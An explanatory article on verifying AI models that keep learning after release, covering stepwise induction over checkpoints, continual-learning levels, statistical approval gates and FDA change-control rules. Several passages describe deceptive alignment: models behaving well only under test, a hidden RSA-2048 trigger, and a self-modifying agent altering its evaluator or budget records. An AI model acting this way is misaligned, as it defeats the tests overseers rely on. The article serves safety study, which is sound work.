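# Verifying AI models that keep learning after release

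## Stepwise verification, and what changes when a model never stops learning

A machine-learning model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the model's outputs score well on some objective. Developers periodically save the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have usually stopped training at some point and released one checkpoint. All users then get the same model, and its weights don't change until the developer releases a successor.

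AI alignment researchers study whether AI systems have the goals their developers intend, and they would like to verify this before anyone relies on a model. The obvious way is to test the finished model, but tests measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime. A capable model with bad goals could behave well while it is probably being tested, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Stepwise verification is one proposed way around this problem. Researchers would start checking while the model is still too simple to deceive anybody, then check that each further stretch of training preserves what the first check established. Supporters of the method had in mind training runs that end, but some newer systems keep learning after release from inputs that nobody selected, and they have no final version. Researchers disagree about whether the method can work for these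 systems. Their answers range from testing every new version before use to restricting this kind of learning altogether.

### The argument as an induction

The reasoning has the same structure as a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Here $M_0$ is the first checkpoint that anyone examines, $M_1$ is the next, and so on up to $M_N$, the one that the developers release.

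- Base case: $M_0$ is acceptable.
- Inductive step: for every $n$ below $N$, if $M_n$ is acceptable, then $M_{n+1}$ is acceptable.
- Conclusion: $M_N$ is acceptable.

"Acceptable" here is a technical term that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, took from his colleague Paul Christiano. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, it stands for any property that meets two conditions. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard training problem much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. Candidate properties include honesty towards the overseer and corrigibility, meaning that the system tolerates correction.

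*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a concrete procedure for the inductive step. In one proposal, a person answers questions with the current model's help, the next model learns to imitate the person-plus-model team, and the cycle repeats. Whenever the target of imitation changes, a person with access to the previous version inspects the new one. The inspector looks for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour, using adversarial attacks (inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) and transparency tools (methods for reading what a network computes internally). Hubinger wants these inspections often enough to catch deception as it starts, because a model that is already deceptive might obscure the evidence. He also suggests looking for a simpler property that rules deception out, such as myopia, where a model picks its output by some fixed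 standard without considering the output's consequences.

Two features of this procedure make the inductive step plausible. The inspector has help from a system that passed the previous inspection, and so little training happens between inspections that the model has no chance to become good at hiding things. In the relaxed-training post, Hubinger needs the guarantee to hold only along the paths that training could actually take, so the procedure may fail on a thoroughly bad model provided that it keeps such a model from arising. His sketch of how this could work assumes that a trusted old version can reliably oversee its successors for some number of further training steps. The old version runs a binary search over the checkpoints saved within that span to find where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and the developers retrain from just before that point.

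Developers could support the inductive step in two ways. They could prove that the update rule, the procedure that turns one state into the next, always turns an acceptable model into another acceptable model, whatever the data. Or they could inspect each new checkpoint as it arrives. Only the general proof gives an induction in the mathematical sense. Inspection gives a chain of $N$ separate findings, each of which partly supports the next. Hubinger's proposals rely on inspection, since nobody has a general proof for the training of large neural networks.

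The base case is also less secure than it looks. A first checkpoint that is too weak to do harm may have no stable goals, and its harmlessness is little evidence of how it will behave after further training. If the first examination waits until the model is capable, the original difficulty returns. Hubinger thinks tools applied only to a finished model are unlikely to expose one that is actively deceiving its examiners. The discussion below concerns the inductive step, but even a perfect step would carry forward any error in the base case.

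### Three ways to learn after release

Continual learning is learning that goes on after release and carries over to later behaviour. It need not involve the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the mechanisms into three levels according to where the change takes place:

- In-context learning (CL1). The system accumulates information over the turns of a single session in its context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. The information affects later answers in that session and disappears when the session ends.
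- Storage-based learning (CL2). The system writes to a store outside the weights and reads from it in later turns or sessions. Chatbot memory belongs here, as do the files in which coding agents keep notes and the document collections from which some systems retrieve passages.
- Parameter-based learning (CL3). The system's own parameters change in response to experience after release, and the changes persist. Usually the parameters are weights, though the authors also count agents that rewrite their own architecture.

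In their terms, a frozen system has none of the three. One product can combine several levels, and a memory store or a set of changing weights can serve one user or all users. The authors exclude fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) that a user orders once, and new versions that a provider releases, because neither is continuous or automatic.

Their notation covers all three levels together. After turn $t$ of session $s$ the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, weights and other settings. An input $x_{s,t}$ arrives, the system produces an output $y_{s,t}$, and the environment returns feedback $r_{s,t}$, perhaps a user's correction or an error message from a program. With $U$ for the update rule, the next state is

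$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t},\ x_{s,t},\ y_{s,t},\ r_{s,t}).$$

The answer to an input $x$ is a random draw from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. Because this distribution depends on the state $z_{s,t}$, the same question can get different answers in different sessions or from different users' copies. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ throughout, so the answer depends only on the question and chance.

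The stepwise argument therefore requires each checkpoint to be a value of $z$, the whole state. A verifier who tracked only the weights of a chatbot with memory would find every checkpoint identical to the last and the inductive step trivially true, even as the chatbot's behaviour drifted with what it had stored. Hubinger had already described a version of this problem in the relaxed-training post. A trained model may itself do some form of learning, and a guarantee about the process that trained it does not automatically extend to that learning. He describes the task as "forwarding" the guarantee from the outer process to the inner one.

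### What a training run that ends makes possible

When a training run ends, developers can examine the last checkpoint for as long as they like before release. Hubinger repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the insides of neural networks, who likened this examination to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. If developers find a problem, they can discard the model and start again. A model that keeps learning after release has no last checkpoint, because each state is already in use while it changes into the next. If updates come in batches, developers keep some of the opportunity to check the model, because they can treat each batch as a small release and examine it first. Within a conversation they lose that opportunity completely, because the state at turn forty lasts only about as long as the user takes to type turn forty-one.

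The developers also know roughly how many steps the run will have, which matters because checks are imperfect. Suppose each step carries a probability $\alpha$ that an unsafe update both occurs and gets past the check, independently of the other steps. The chance that all $N$ steps are sound is then $(1-\alpha)^N$. A team that plans 1,000 steps and wants 99% confidence in the whole run needs $\alpha$ of about one in 100,000, and can decide whether its checks are that good. Without a known $N$, the team can't do this calculation, and for any fixed $\alpha$ above zero, the chance that every step is sound shrinks towards zero as the steps go on. At the pace of real products, it shrinks quickly. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, produces a new checkpoint of its coding model Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. If $\alpha$ were one in 1,000, the chance that a year of such updates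 contained no false approval (an unsafe update that the check lets through) would be about 17%, and after two years about 3%. A developer can avoid this by requiring each check to be more reliable than the one before, so that the total risk stays within an error budget, but the checks then have to keep improving for as long as the system learns.

Developers can also choose the data during a training run, but they largely cannot do so afterwards. In the formula above, $x$ and $r$ come from outside, and the system's own output $y$ affects what comes next. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a passive form of this loop, where users' reactions to an answer shape the next question, from an active form, where the system picks its own next input, for instance by choosing which tool to call. In both forms, the inputs after release follow a different distribution from those in testing, and that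 distribution can keep shifting. According to the relaxed-training post, training can give an average-case guarantee of acceptable behaviour, but only if the distribution does not shift.

Even without a shift, the guarantee is weaker than one might expect. A calculation in the same post assumes that the model behaves acceptably with a fixed but unknown probability at each step, and starts from a uniform prior over that probability. If the model has behaved acceptably $m$ times in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in $n$ steps of deployment is $n/(m+n+1)$. With a million clean tests and a million uses, that chance is one half. With a million clean tests and 400 million uses, which is one day's traffic for Cursor's autocomplete model, it is over 99%. The uniform prior is harsh, since it treats a model that misbehaves half the time as being as likely as one that almost never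 does, and a single unacceptable act need not be a disaster. Hubinger's view is that the guarantee is reassuring only where training steps far outnumber deployment steps. All of this assumes a fixed model. In a learning system the unknown probability changes between uses, and past tests become less informative with every update.

Training can also pause. Developers can stop a run overnight, test a frozen copy, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if the copy fails, and nobody outside the company notices. After release, how disruptive a pause is depends on the level at which the system learns. Pausing weight updates disrupts fairly little, because users keep the version they have until the new one passes. Pausing a memory store means the system cannot use a note until something has checked it, possibly in the middle of the task for which it wrote the note. Going back is also harder after release,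 because a user may have come to depend on what the rollback erases. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it would be ideal to test after every adaptation, but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They would rather forecast where a system's behaviour is heading.

### From a line of checkpoints to a tree

The finite argument also assumes a single line of checkpoints. Stephanie Chan, a researcher who gave the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, observes that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. Once copies learn separately, that assumption fails, and the checkpoints form a tree with the released model at its root.

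A company that gives each of 1,000 customers its own copy of a model and updates every copy nightly makes 365,000 checkpoints a year. If a test suite takes an hour per checkpoint, a year's tests take about 42 years of machine time, which a large company could buy. If a person also spends ten minutes reading each test report, the company needs about thirty full-time readers, which is expensive but possible. If the company instead had a million users whose memory stores each changed once a day, spending ten minutes on each change would require about 30,000 full-time readers, so people could realistically inspect only a sample.

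Branching also changes what a given error rate means. Each customer's copy gets 365 updates a year, so if each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false approval, a particular copy has about a 69% chance of getting through the year without one. Across the whole tree, the company should expect 365 false approvals. The figure for a single copy is the relevant one if a bad copy would only give one law firm poor advice, but the company has to consider the whole tree if a single bad copy could do damage far beyond the customer that uses it. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since the copies share an ancestor and may go through the same kind of training. Correlation between errors raises both the chance of a year with no false approvals and the chance of a year with many.

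Branches can also rejoin. Two copies may read and write a common memory store, or a developer may pool what many copies have learned into one update, and the resulting state then has several parents. The inductive step above covers only states with one parent, and two acceptable states may combine into an unacceptable one. Suppose one copy of an office assistant has stored a customer's billing records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another copy writes to outside suppliers all day but has never seen a billing record. Each may be acceptable on its own, but if they begin to share a memory store, the second copy could leak the records. The verifier therefore needs an additional premise, that every permitted way of combining acceptable states gives an acceptable state, and checks on separate copies provide no evidence for it.

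### What survives, and under what conditions

If each step is certain, stepwise verification works even for a model that never stops learning, because induction applies to sequences with no last member. If the base case holds and the step holds for every $n$, then every checkpoint is acceptable and no final examination is necessary. In principle, the same reasoning covers a tree of versions, provided that the step holds for every child of every acceptable state. With the extra premise about combination, it also covers branches that rejoin. The objection that a continual learner has no last version to certify is therefore weaker than it sounds.

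Certainty about the inductive step is hard to achieve because the step has to hold for every experience the system might have after release, including anything that a user, an attacker or another program might feed it. The property must also be one that can carry over from one state to the next. A model's refusal of harmful requests today, for example, puts no limit on how tomorrow's update will change its answers. Mathematicians who meet this obstacle strengthen the hypothesis. They prove by induction a more demanding claim that does carry over, then derive from it the claim they wanted. For a learning system, the stronger property would have to include something about how the system responds to new information. Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had longer to think or knew more about its situation. An inspector who looked only at present behaviour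 would approve that model, correctly by the test applied, and continual learning would then supply the missing information.

The guarantee is much weaker when each step is verified only with some probability. If each check has an independent probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, confidence that all $N$ are right is $(1-\alpha)^N$, which falls towards zero as updates accumulate unless learning is limited or the checks become steadily stricter. Small declines can also add up without any check making a mistake, because tests have a tolerance. If a model refuses 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points between runs, so a true fall of half a point will usually pass as noise. After sixty nightly updates that each lower the rate by half a point, the model refuses only 65%, even though each version looked like the one before.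 Comparing each version with the first checkpoint as well as the previous one catches this drift, but works less well once the system has taken on tasks that the first checkpoint never had.

Verifying steps only on tested inputs is weaker still, and more testing does not fix this. Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until those factors appear in its input. Testers cannot produce that input because they would have to factor the number first, but the model can recognise the factors by multiplying them. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave. The date could serve as a cruder signal. A frozen model could also contain such a trigger, but continual learning makes the problem worse because each update could create a new one,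 and the system keeps receiving inputs from a world that has changed since the test.

### Which systems keep learning at the end of 2026

All chatbots and agents learn in context, and learning through memory is now common. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes memory features as standard in ChatGPT and Claude, which summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and add it to the context window at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load instruction files in the same way, and when a long task fills the window, they compress hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) and continue from there. Pacchiardi and colleagues (May 2026) likewise treat memory as widely used and changes to the weights as a subject of research.

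Some products nonetheless update their models' weights after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a Cursor post from March 2026, describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to train its Composer model on how users respond to its work. Collecting the responses, training on them and releasing the new checkpoint all fit within the five-hour cycle. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from which suggestions users accept or reject, and the company releases new versions of it throughout the day, whereas most providers release a named model every few months. This is a borderline case under the definition of Pacchiardi and colleagues, because Cursor is releasing new versions, but on an automatic cycle and based on users' behaviour. It is also the easiest arrangement to verify, because all users share one line of checkpoints and there is an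 interval before each release in which a test could run.

Companies also sell customer-specific learning, the branching kind. Inc. Russia reported that by early November 2026 an eighteen-person start-up called Trajectory had opened its platform to the public. Customers choose a model with freely available weights, connect the platform to their own applications and collect data on how well the model does. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Clients include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Rogo, which makes financial software. They use the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Several rivals sell comparable services.

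There is no public sign that the leading general-purpose models learn in their weights after release. The overhang post says that no frontier model does, and the releases of late 2026 fit that description. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) records that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November as numbered versions with a model card, the document that reports a model's test results. Cost is probably one reason these models don't learn in their weights. A provider keeps prices down by answering many users at once with the same weights, and it loses that saving if each user's weights differ. According to the post, weight-based learning is therefore likely to arrive first where a provider can compute an update offline and share it among many users, or where a company can afford its own checkpoint.

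Research is moving quickly, though most results so far come from small models. In October 2026 Google researchers published a "sleep" framework, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. In a scheduled offline phase it moves that information into previously dormant parameters, then generates practice data for itself, filters the data and trains on what remains. The offline phase would give a verifier a natural place to pause for a test, but the self-generated data would make verification harder because developers don't choose it. Google has not put the method into a product, and the mathematics experiment used an open model of 8 billion parameters. At Georgia Tech, researchers built a method called Synapse that trains new facts into existing models.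 According to Inc. Russia, one model answered 74% of questions about invented events correctly with Synapse, compared with 63% with one of the best alternative methods. The team has not yet tested Synapse as a system that updates continuously on real news.

On 16 November, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted a preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edits some of those weights directly, without a training procedure. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), found no independent replication. In eight reported sessions under the preprint's second protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began from the original weights, so the experiment tested single steps from the same starting point, not a sequence of steps. Fan, Liu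 and their co-authors want a person to approve each model that such a process produces, and Trajectory's founders also insist on keeping people in control of retraining.

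## Approving each new version before it is used

A developer can keep the deployed version frozen while collecting users' corrections and training a copy on them in the background. At intervals, the developer freezes the copy, tests it, and releases it only if it passes. Continual learning then becomes a series of ordinary releases, and the inductive step concerns two frozen versions, the one in use and its proposed replacement.

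The main advantage of this method is that it requires little knowledge of how the model learns. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, assume that a manufacturer may propose any change at all, including a harmful one. In their framework the regulator judges every version by measured performance alone, whether it is a simple formula or a large neural network. An approval process that works under that assumption also works when thousands of strangers supplied the training data, or when nobody understands the update rule. The developer can also try again after a failure, as with a model whose training ends before release, because a version that fails never reaches users and there is always a tested one to return to.

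Even routine updates are worth checking before use. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses and is meant to have a false-positive rate of at most 10%. When researchers swapped its language model for another from the same company, that rate rose from 8.2% to 78.0% on one benchmark.

Approving each new version before it is used delays updates. Weight updates can wait for a test and memory notes sometimes can, but a correction in the middle of a conversation can't. The proposal is therefore mainly suited to weight updates and, with some loss of convenience, to memory.

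### How a series of passes can make a model worse

Feng and colleagues, biostatisticians at the University of Washington, were responding to a 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until then, the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Under the proposal, manufacturers could describe their intended changes in advance, together with a procedure for checking them, and then make the changes without further review. The proposal did not specify what the procedure should be.

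Approval can be treated as online hypothesis testing, in which hypotheses arrive one after another with no known end. For each proposed version, the null hypothesis is that it is not an acceptable replacement. The developer approves the version only if the test rejects that hypothesis, so approving an unacceptable version means rejecting a true null hypothesis. Later proposals may depend on the results of earlier tests.

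Software of this kind usually has more than one measure of quality. A diagnostic program has a sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Write $m_k(f)$ for the value of measure $k$ in version $f$, and $\varepsilon_k$ for the loss on that measure that the regulator will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. Then $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ if

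$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f)\ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

The margin is justified because no finite test can prove that a measure hasn't fallen at all, and because a margin of zero would block a version that lost a little specificity but gained a lot of sensitivity.

But the margin also lets a model get steadily worse. Take a margin of 0.05 on both measures, and suppose that each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Each loss is half of what the rule tolerates, and each update improves something, so every version is an acceptable replacement for its predecessor. After 20 updates each measure has fallen ten times and risen ten times, which gives

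$$10 \times 0.0125 - 10 \times 0.025 = -0.125.$$

For a chatbot, the two measures might be the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. A model that began at 90% on both would have fallen to 77.5% on both after passing 20 tests in a row. Better measurement would not help, because every test result was correct.

Drugs can gradually get worse over a series of approvals if each new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the last one approved. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues think software is more prone to it than drugs are, because a company can produce a new version quickly and cheaply. They also point out that companies don't always change a product to improve it. Drug makers have modified drugs to extend patents and to hinder competitors, who then have to compare their products with a changing standard.

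If each version is compared with the first one, the second update in the worked example fails, because both measures are then 0.0125 below their starting values. However, this comparison doesn't protect later improvements. If a model has risen from 0.70 to 0.80 on both measures, later versions can lose most of that gain while still beating the original. There may also be no single best version to compare with, because one approved version may have the highest sensitivity and another the highest specificity.

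So the reference has to include every version that the gate has approved. Then no measure can end up more than 0.05 below the highest value that any approved version reached, however many updates follow. A hundred approved versions would mean a hundred comparisons, but Feng and colleagues use a technique called gate-keeping to avoid dividing the permitted error among them. The developer compares the candidate with the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A false approval can only happen if the candidate wrongly passes the first comparison it ought to fail, so every comparison can use the full permitted error. The developer has to keep all the old versions in working order, since each comparison needs results from both the candidate and the older version.

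### What happened in the simulations

The paper compares six policies. Fixed keeps the first version forever, and Blind approves every candidate. Baseline tests each candidate against the first version at an error level of 0.05, and Reset tests it against the current version at the same level. None of these four both limits how many mistakes accumulate and lets the model improve.

The other two policies compare each candidate with all approved versions and also track accumulated error. BAC (bad approval count) caps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) caps the number of bad approvals relative to the number of real improvements, so a developer whose versions keep getting better is allowed more of them. It measures improvement by counting "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have proved superior to the previous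 benchmark. If it counted all approvals instead, a developer could inflate the total by switching back and forth between two nearly equivalent models.

Each simulation ran 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 on sensitivity and specificity. In one, every proposal followed the alternating pattern of the worked example. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternately worsened and improved for ten steps at a time. In the third, the developer honestly retrained the same model on a growing dataset. The table gives the sensitivity for each simulation; specificity followed a similar pattern.

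| Policy | A candidate must pass against | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall | Average sensitivity, honest retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (no candidate passes) | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | nothing | omitted | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Reset | the current version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| BAC | every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
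| BABR | every approved version | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Reset, which compares each update with the current version, fails in the slow decline. Over 200 steps it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, while BAC and BABR approved about one. In the rise-and-fall case, Baseline is the weak policy. It approved about 42 updates and finished at 0.749, while the policies that kept track of the peak finished near 0.80. Reset did very well there, so comparing with the current version isn't always a mistake. Its weakness shows only when losses are frequent and each is small enough to fit within the margin, as one would expect from nightly updates.

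The last column shows the drawback of the careful policies. With honest retraining, Blind was best on average because it approved every improvement at once, while the careful policies delayed updates for much of the run until there was enough evidence. By the end, all the policies that permitted updates had reached nearly the same accuracy. In a simulation where every proposed update was four points better than the current version, BAC averaged 0.753 and Blind averaged 0.790. A few points of average performance seems a small loss in exchange for protection against a persistent decline. But these were binary classifiers with two measures, and the patients came from a population that stayed the same.

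### An error budget for a sequence with no end

Comparing each candidate with every approved version stops tolerated losses from adding up, but the tests will sometimes be wrong, and at a fixed error rate those errors accumulate. With tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one unacceptable candidate has been approved can exceed 50% after fourteen such candidates have been tested.

The remedy is to make the allowances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Suppose the developer will accept a 5% chance of ever approving a bad version, over the whole life of the system. Then the $n$-th test can have an error probability of

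$$\alpha_n = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{n^2} \approx \frac{0.0304}{n^2},$$

and because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, all the allowances together come to exactly 0.05. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this schedule for AI systems that propose changes to themselves. Their proof is short. Given everything that has happened before test $n$, a bad candidate passes with probability at most $\alpha_n$, and the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. The errors don't have to be independent, which is useful, since successive versions share most of their training and later proposals respond to earlier results.

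What the schedule costs is easiest to see with a simple safety requirement, that a version's failure rate should be below 0.001. Suppose the developer runs $m$ trials and approves the version only if none fails. A version whose true failure rate is 0.001 or worse passes with probability at most $0.999^m$, so the developer needs

$$0.999^m \le \alpha_n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha_n)}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 1000\,\ln(1/\alpha_n).$$

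| Update | Allowed error | Failure-free trials needed | Chance that a version with a true failure rate of 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | about 3,500 | 70% |
| 365 | 0.00000023 | about 15,300 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000000003 | about 21,900 | 11% |

The number of trials needed for the $n$th update grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $n$. Updating every five hours, Cursor would reach its 10,000th update in under six years, and that update would need only about six times as many trials as the first. A year of nightly updates would take about 4.9 million trials, which a company could run if a computer does the grading.

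The last column shows that a version failing once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the requirement, has only about a one-in-five chance of passing by the end of the first year. The developer can improve those odds by running more trials and allowing a few failures, with both numbers fixed in advance. Otherwise the gate will reject most good updates along with the bad ones.

Branching makes the total number of trials much larger. If 1,000 copies are updated nightly and share one budget, the last of the year's 365,000 updates needs about 29,100 trials, less than twice the figure for a single line, but all the updates together need nearly ten billion. If the company instead gives each copy its own 5% budget, up to 50 copies on average could receive a bad update at some point.

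Wu and colleagues add some bookkeeping rules that are easy to get wrong. The index $n$ counts every test, including those that a candidate fails or a crash interrupts. The developer has to commit to the allowance before seeing any results, and restarting the software must not reset the count. The system must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, which matters in practice for an AI agent with access to its own code.

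### When the budget runs out

A shrinking allowance creates the opposite risk, that the gate stops approving updates. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the letter they use for the permitted error. In the example above, a team that can run only 3,500 trials per update can approve the first update but no later one, since even the second needs about 4,900. For the same reason, any gate that relies on testing alone can approve only a limited number of updates unless the tests keep growing.

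In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested approval gates on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows while the underlying language model stays the same. Each gate faced 900 rounds of proposals (30 rounds in each of five runs, for six combinations of model and benchmark), with 200 validation examples per benchmark. A greedy gate accepted any candidate with a higher score, and 45.59% of the updates it accepted did not improve performance on unseen questions. Two other gates limited the chance of any false approval over all rounds. One accepted no updates and the other accepted three.

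Feng and colleagues avoid alpha-death by using a window in their BAC policy. Each test uses some of the developer's allowance, which is restored once that test drops out of the window. Their simulations used a window of 15 steps and capped the expected number of bad approvals within it at 0.2. This lets approvals continue indefinitely, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. A year of nightly decisions contains about 23 such windows, so the cap would permit between four and five bad approvals a year on average. Feng and colleagues accept that no automatic policy can control errors forever without sacrificing a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with the automatic policy running in between.

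Another option is to limit the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Gao and colleagues propose a gate that does this and becomes more permissive after a run of good updates. In the same experiments, 2.78% of the updates it accepted were no improvement, and its average final gain was the highest of any gate, at 24.8 percentage points. The greedy gate's average works out at 23.6, so the difference on the benchmarks was only about one point. Gao and colleagues' gate also compares each candidate with the current version only and tolerates a loss of up to 0.10, so bio-creep is possible in principle. It hardly appeared in 30 rounds, where the average worst fall from a peak was 0.047 points.

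The right budget depends on the harm a bad update could do. For accuracy on a question-answering benchmark, a small share of bad updates is fine as long as the score trends upwards. For a property such as never helping an attacker into a hospital network, 3% of a hundred accepted updates is three unsafe versions, and each may serve every user until somebody notices. Such a property needs the lifetime budget, so the developer has to run more trials or accept fewer updates. Self-evolving agents that follow this stricter rule may stop changing. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate with an error allowance that shrinks with each edit and acknowledges that the gate may decline every edit indefinitely.

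### Fresh trials that represent actual use

This arithmetic assumes that each trial is fresh, meaning that nobody used it to train or choose the candidate. Otherwise, in an extreme case that Sun and colleagues describe, a version could behave perfectly on every stored test case, and so pass the benchmark every time, but behave wrongly on everything else. Their solution is to freeze the candidate before generating the test data.

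The experiments used two AI analysts, with a language model proposing one update per round for ten rounds, in 20 separate runs. One analyst judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, and the other decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The safety property was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With fresh data and a budget that shrinks as $1/n^2$, no version above the limit was deployed in any run, and the analysts reached 82% and 96% of the statistical power that an ideal gate achieved. On the drug task, a fixed benchmark let through a version above the limit in 20% of runs, and a gate that only checked whether the new version was better than the current one at detecting real effects did so in every run. The fixed benchmark worked on the shopping task, where its cases happened to include the situations in which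 the bad updates failed.

This is good evidence that the method works when researchers can easily generate new trials and know the right answer. Here they could do both because they simulated the data, and so knew which products were equivalent. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of situation they simulated. In a check of the drug analyst on 690 other situations, the error rate was above 5% in 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%. Each analyst's memory also stayed frozen while a version was in use, so what it learned from one study could influence the next version but not the current version's decisions.

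Nobody can simulate a language model's users as well as that. A developer can sample real conversations, but somebody then has to judge whether each response was a failure. If a person spent one minute on each, the 4.9 million trials for a year of nightly updates would keep about 45 people busy full time. An automated grader costs less but makes its own mistakes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the developer use a separate calibration sample to estimate how far off the grader may be, then subtract that from the candidate's score. If the grader is poor, the result is inconclusive however high the score. The scheme also includes protected tests, and failing any of them blocks the update no matter how much the main objective has improved. That seems right for safety measures, which a developer shouldn't be able to trade for usefulness.

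Some of a model's answers can only be checked much later. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose results can take up to 30 months to check against a doctor's diagnosis, and the results affect what doctors and patients do in the meantime. Similarly, a new version of an assistant changes what people ask it to do. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* includes a correction for the shift that an edit causes, but Wu and colleagues note that the combination of gate and correction has not been proved safe.

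Sun and colleagues also assume that a version cannot tell a simulated study from a real one, and this is the most important assumption for alignment. It is reasonable for a drug-trial analyst, but a deceptive model would violate it on purpose, and millions of clean trials would then be evidence of little beyond its behaviour under test. The statistics can guarantee that a measured property carries over from one version to the next only if the measurement is sound.

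### When the ranking of versions keeps changing

Feng and colleagues identify another limit of their method. Its guarantees hold when the population stays the same and, with a modified test, can also hold when the population changes but the ranking of versions does not. For instance, if every patient gets harder to diagnose in winter, all versions do worse but the better one is still better. If the rankings keep changing, last month's data no longer indicate which version will be better next month. They say that even defining an error is then difficult, because an approval that looks bad today may look very good the day after tomorrow.

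In a simulation of this, the versions' performance rose and fell in waves, and each proposed version was worse on average than the one in use. When the waves moved together, error rates were about the same as with no trend. When the waves were half a cycle apart, the worse version looked better at certain moments, and BAC sometimes approved it. BAC approved fewer than one update per run on average, but this still lowered average sensitivity from 0.712 to 0.687. At the last step, sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a developer who had never updated.

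An accounting assistant might face the same problem. One version could be better at ordinary bookkeeping questions and another at tax returns, so tests in June and January would favour different versions. A general-purpose assistant gets many such mixtures of questions, and they change as people find new uses for it. The paper recommends checking that the rankings are reasonably constant before relying on either of its policies. A developer can check by running several old versions on current traffic. If their order keeps changing, an approval is little guide to how well a version will compare next month.

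### What the law requires

US and European rules both allow a system to change after approval according to a plan approved in advance. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019 and issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Under the guidance, a manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device should describe the modifications it plans, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

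The company therefore tests each version itself, and the regulator checks in advance that the company's procedure is good enough. Changes outside the plan may still require a new submission, and the guidance sets out when they do, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, so the recommendations describe what the agency expects to see.

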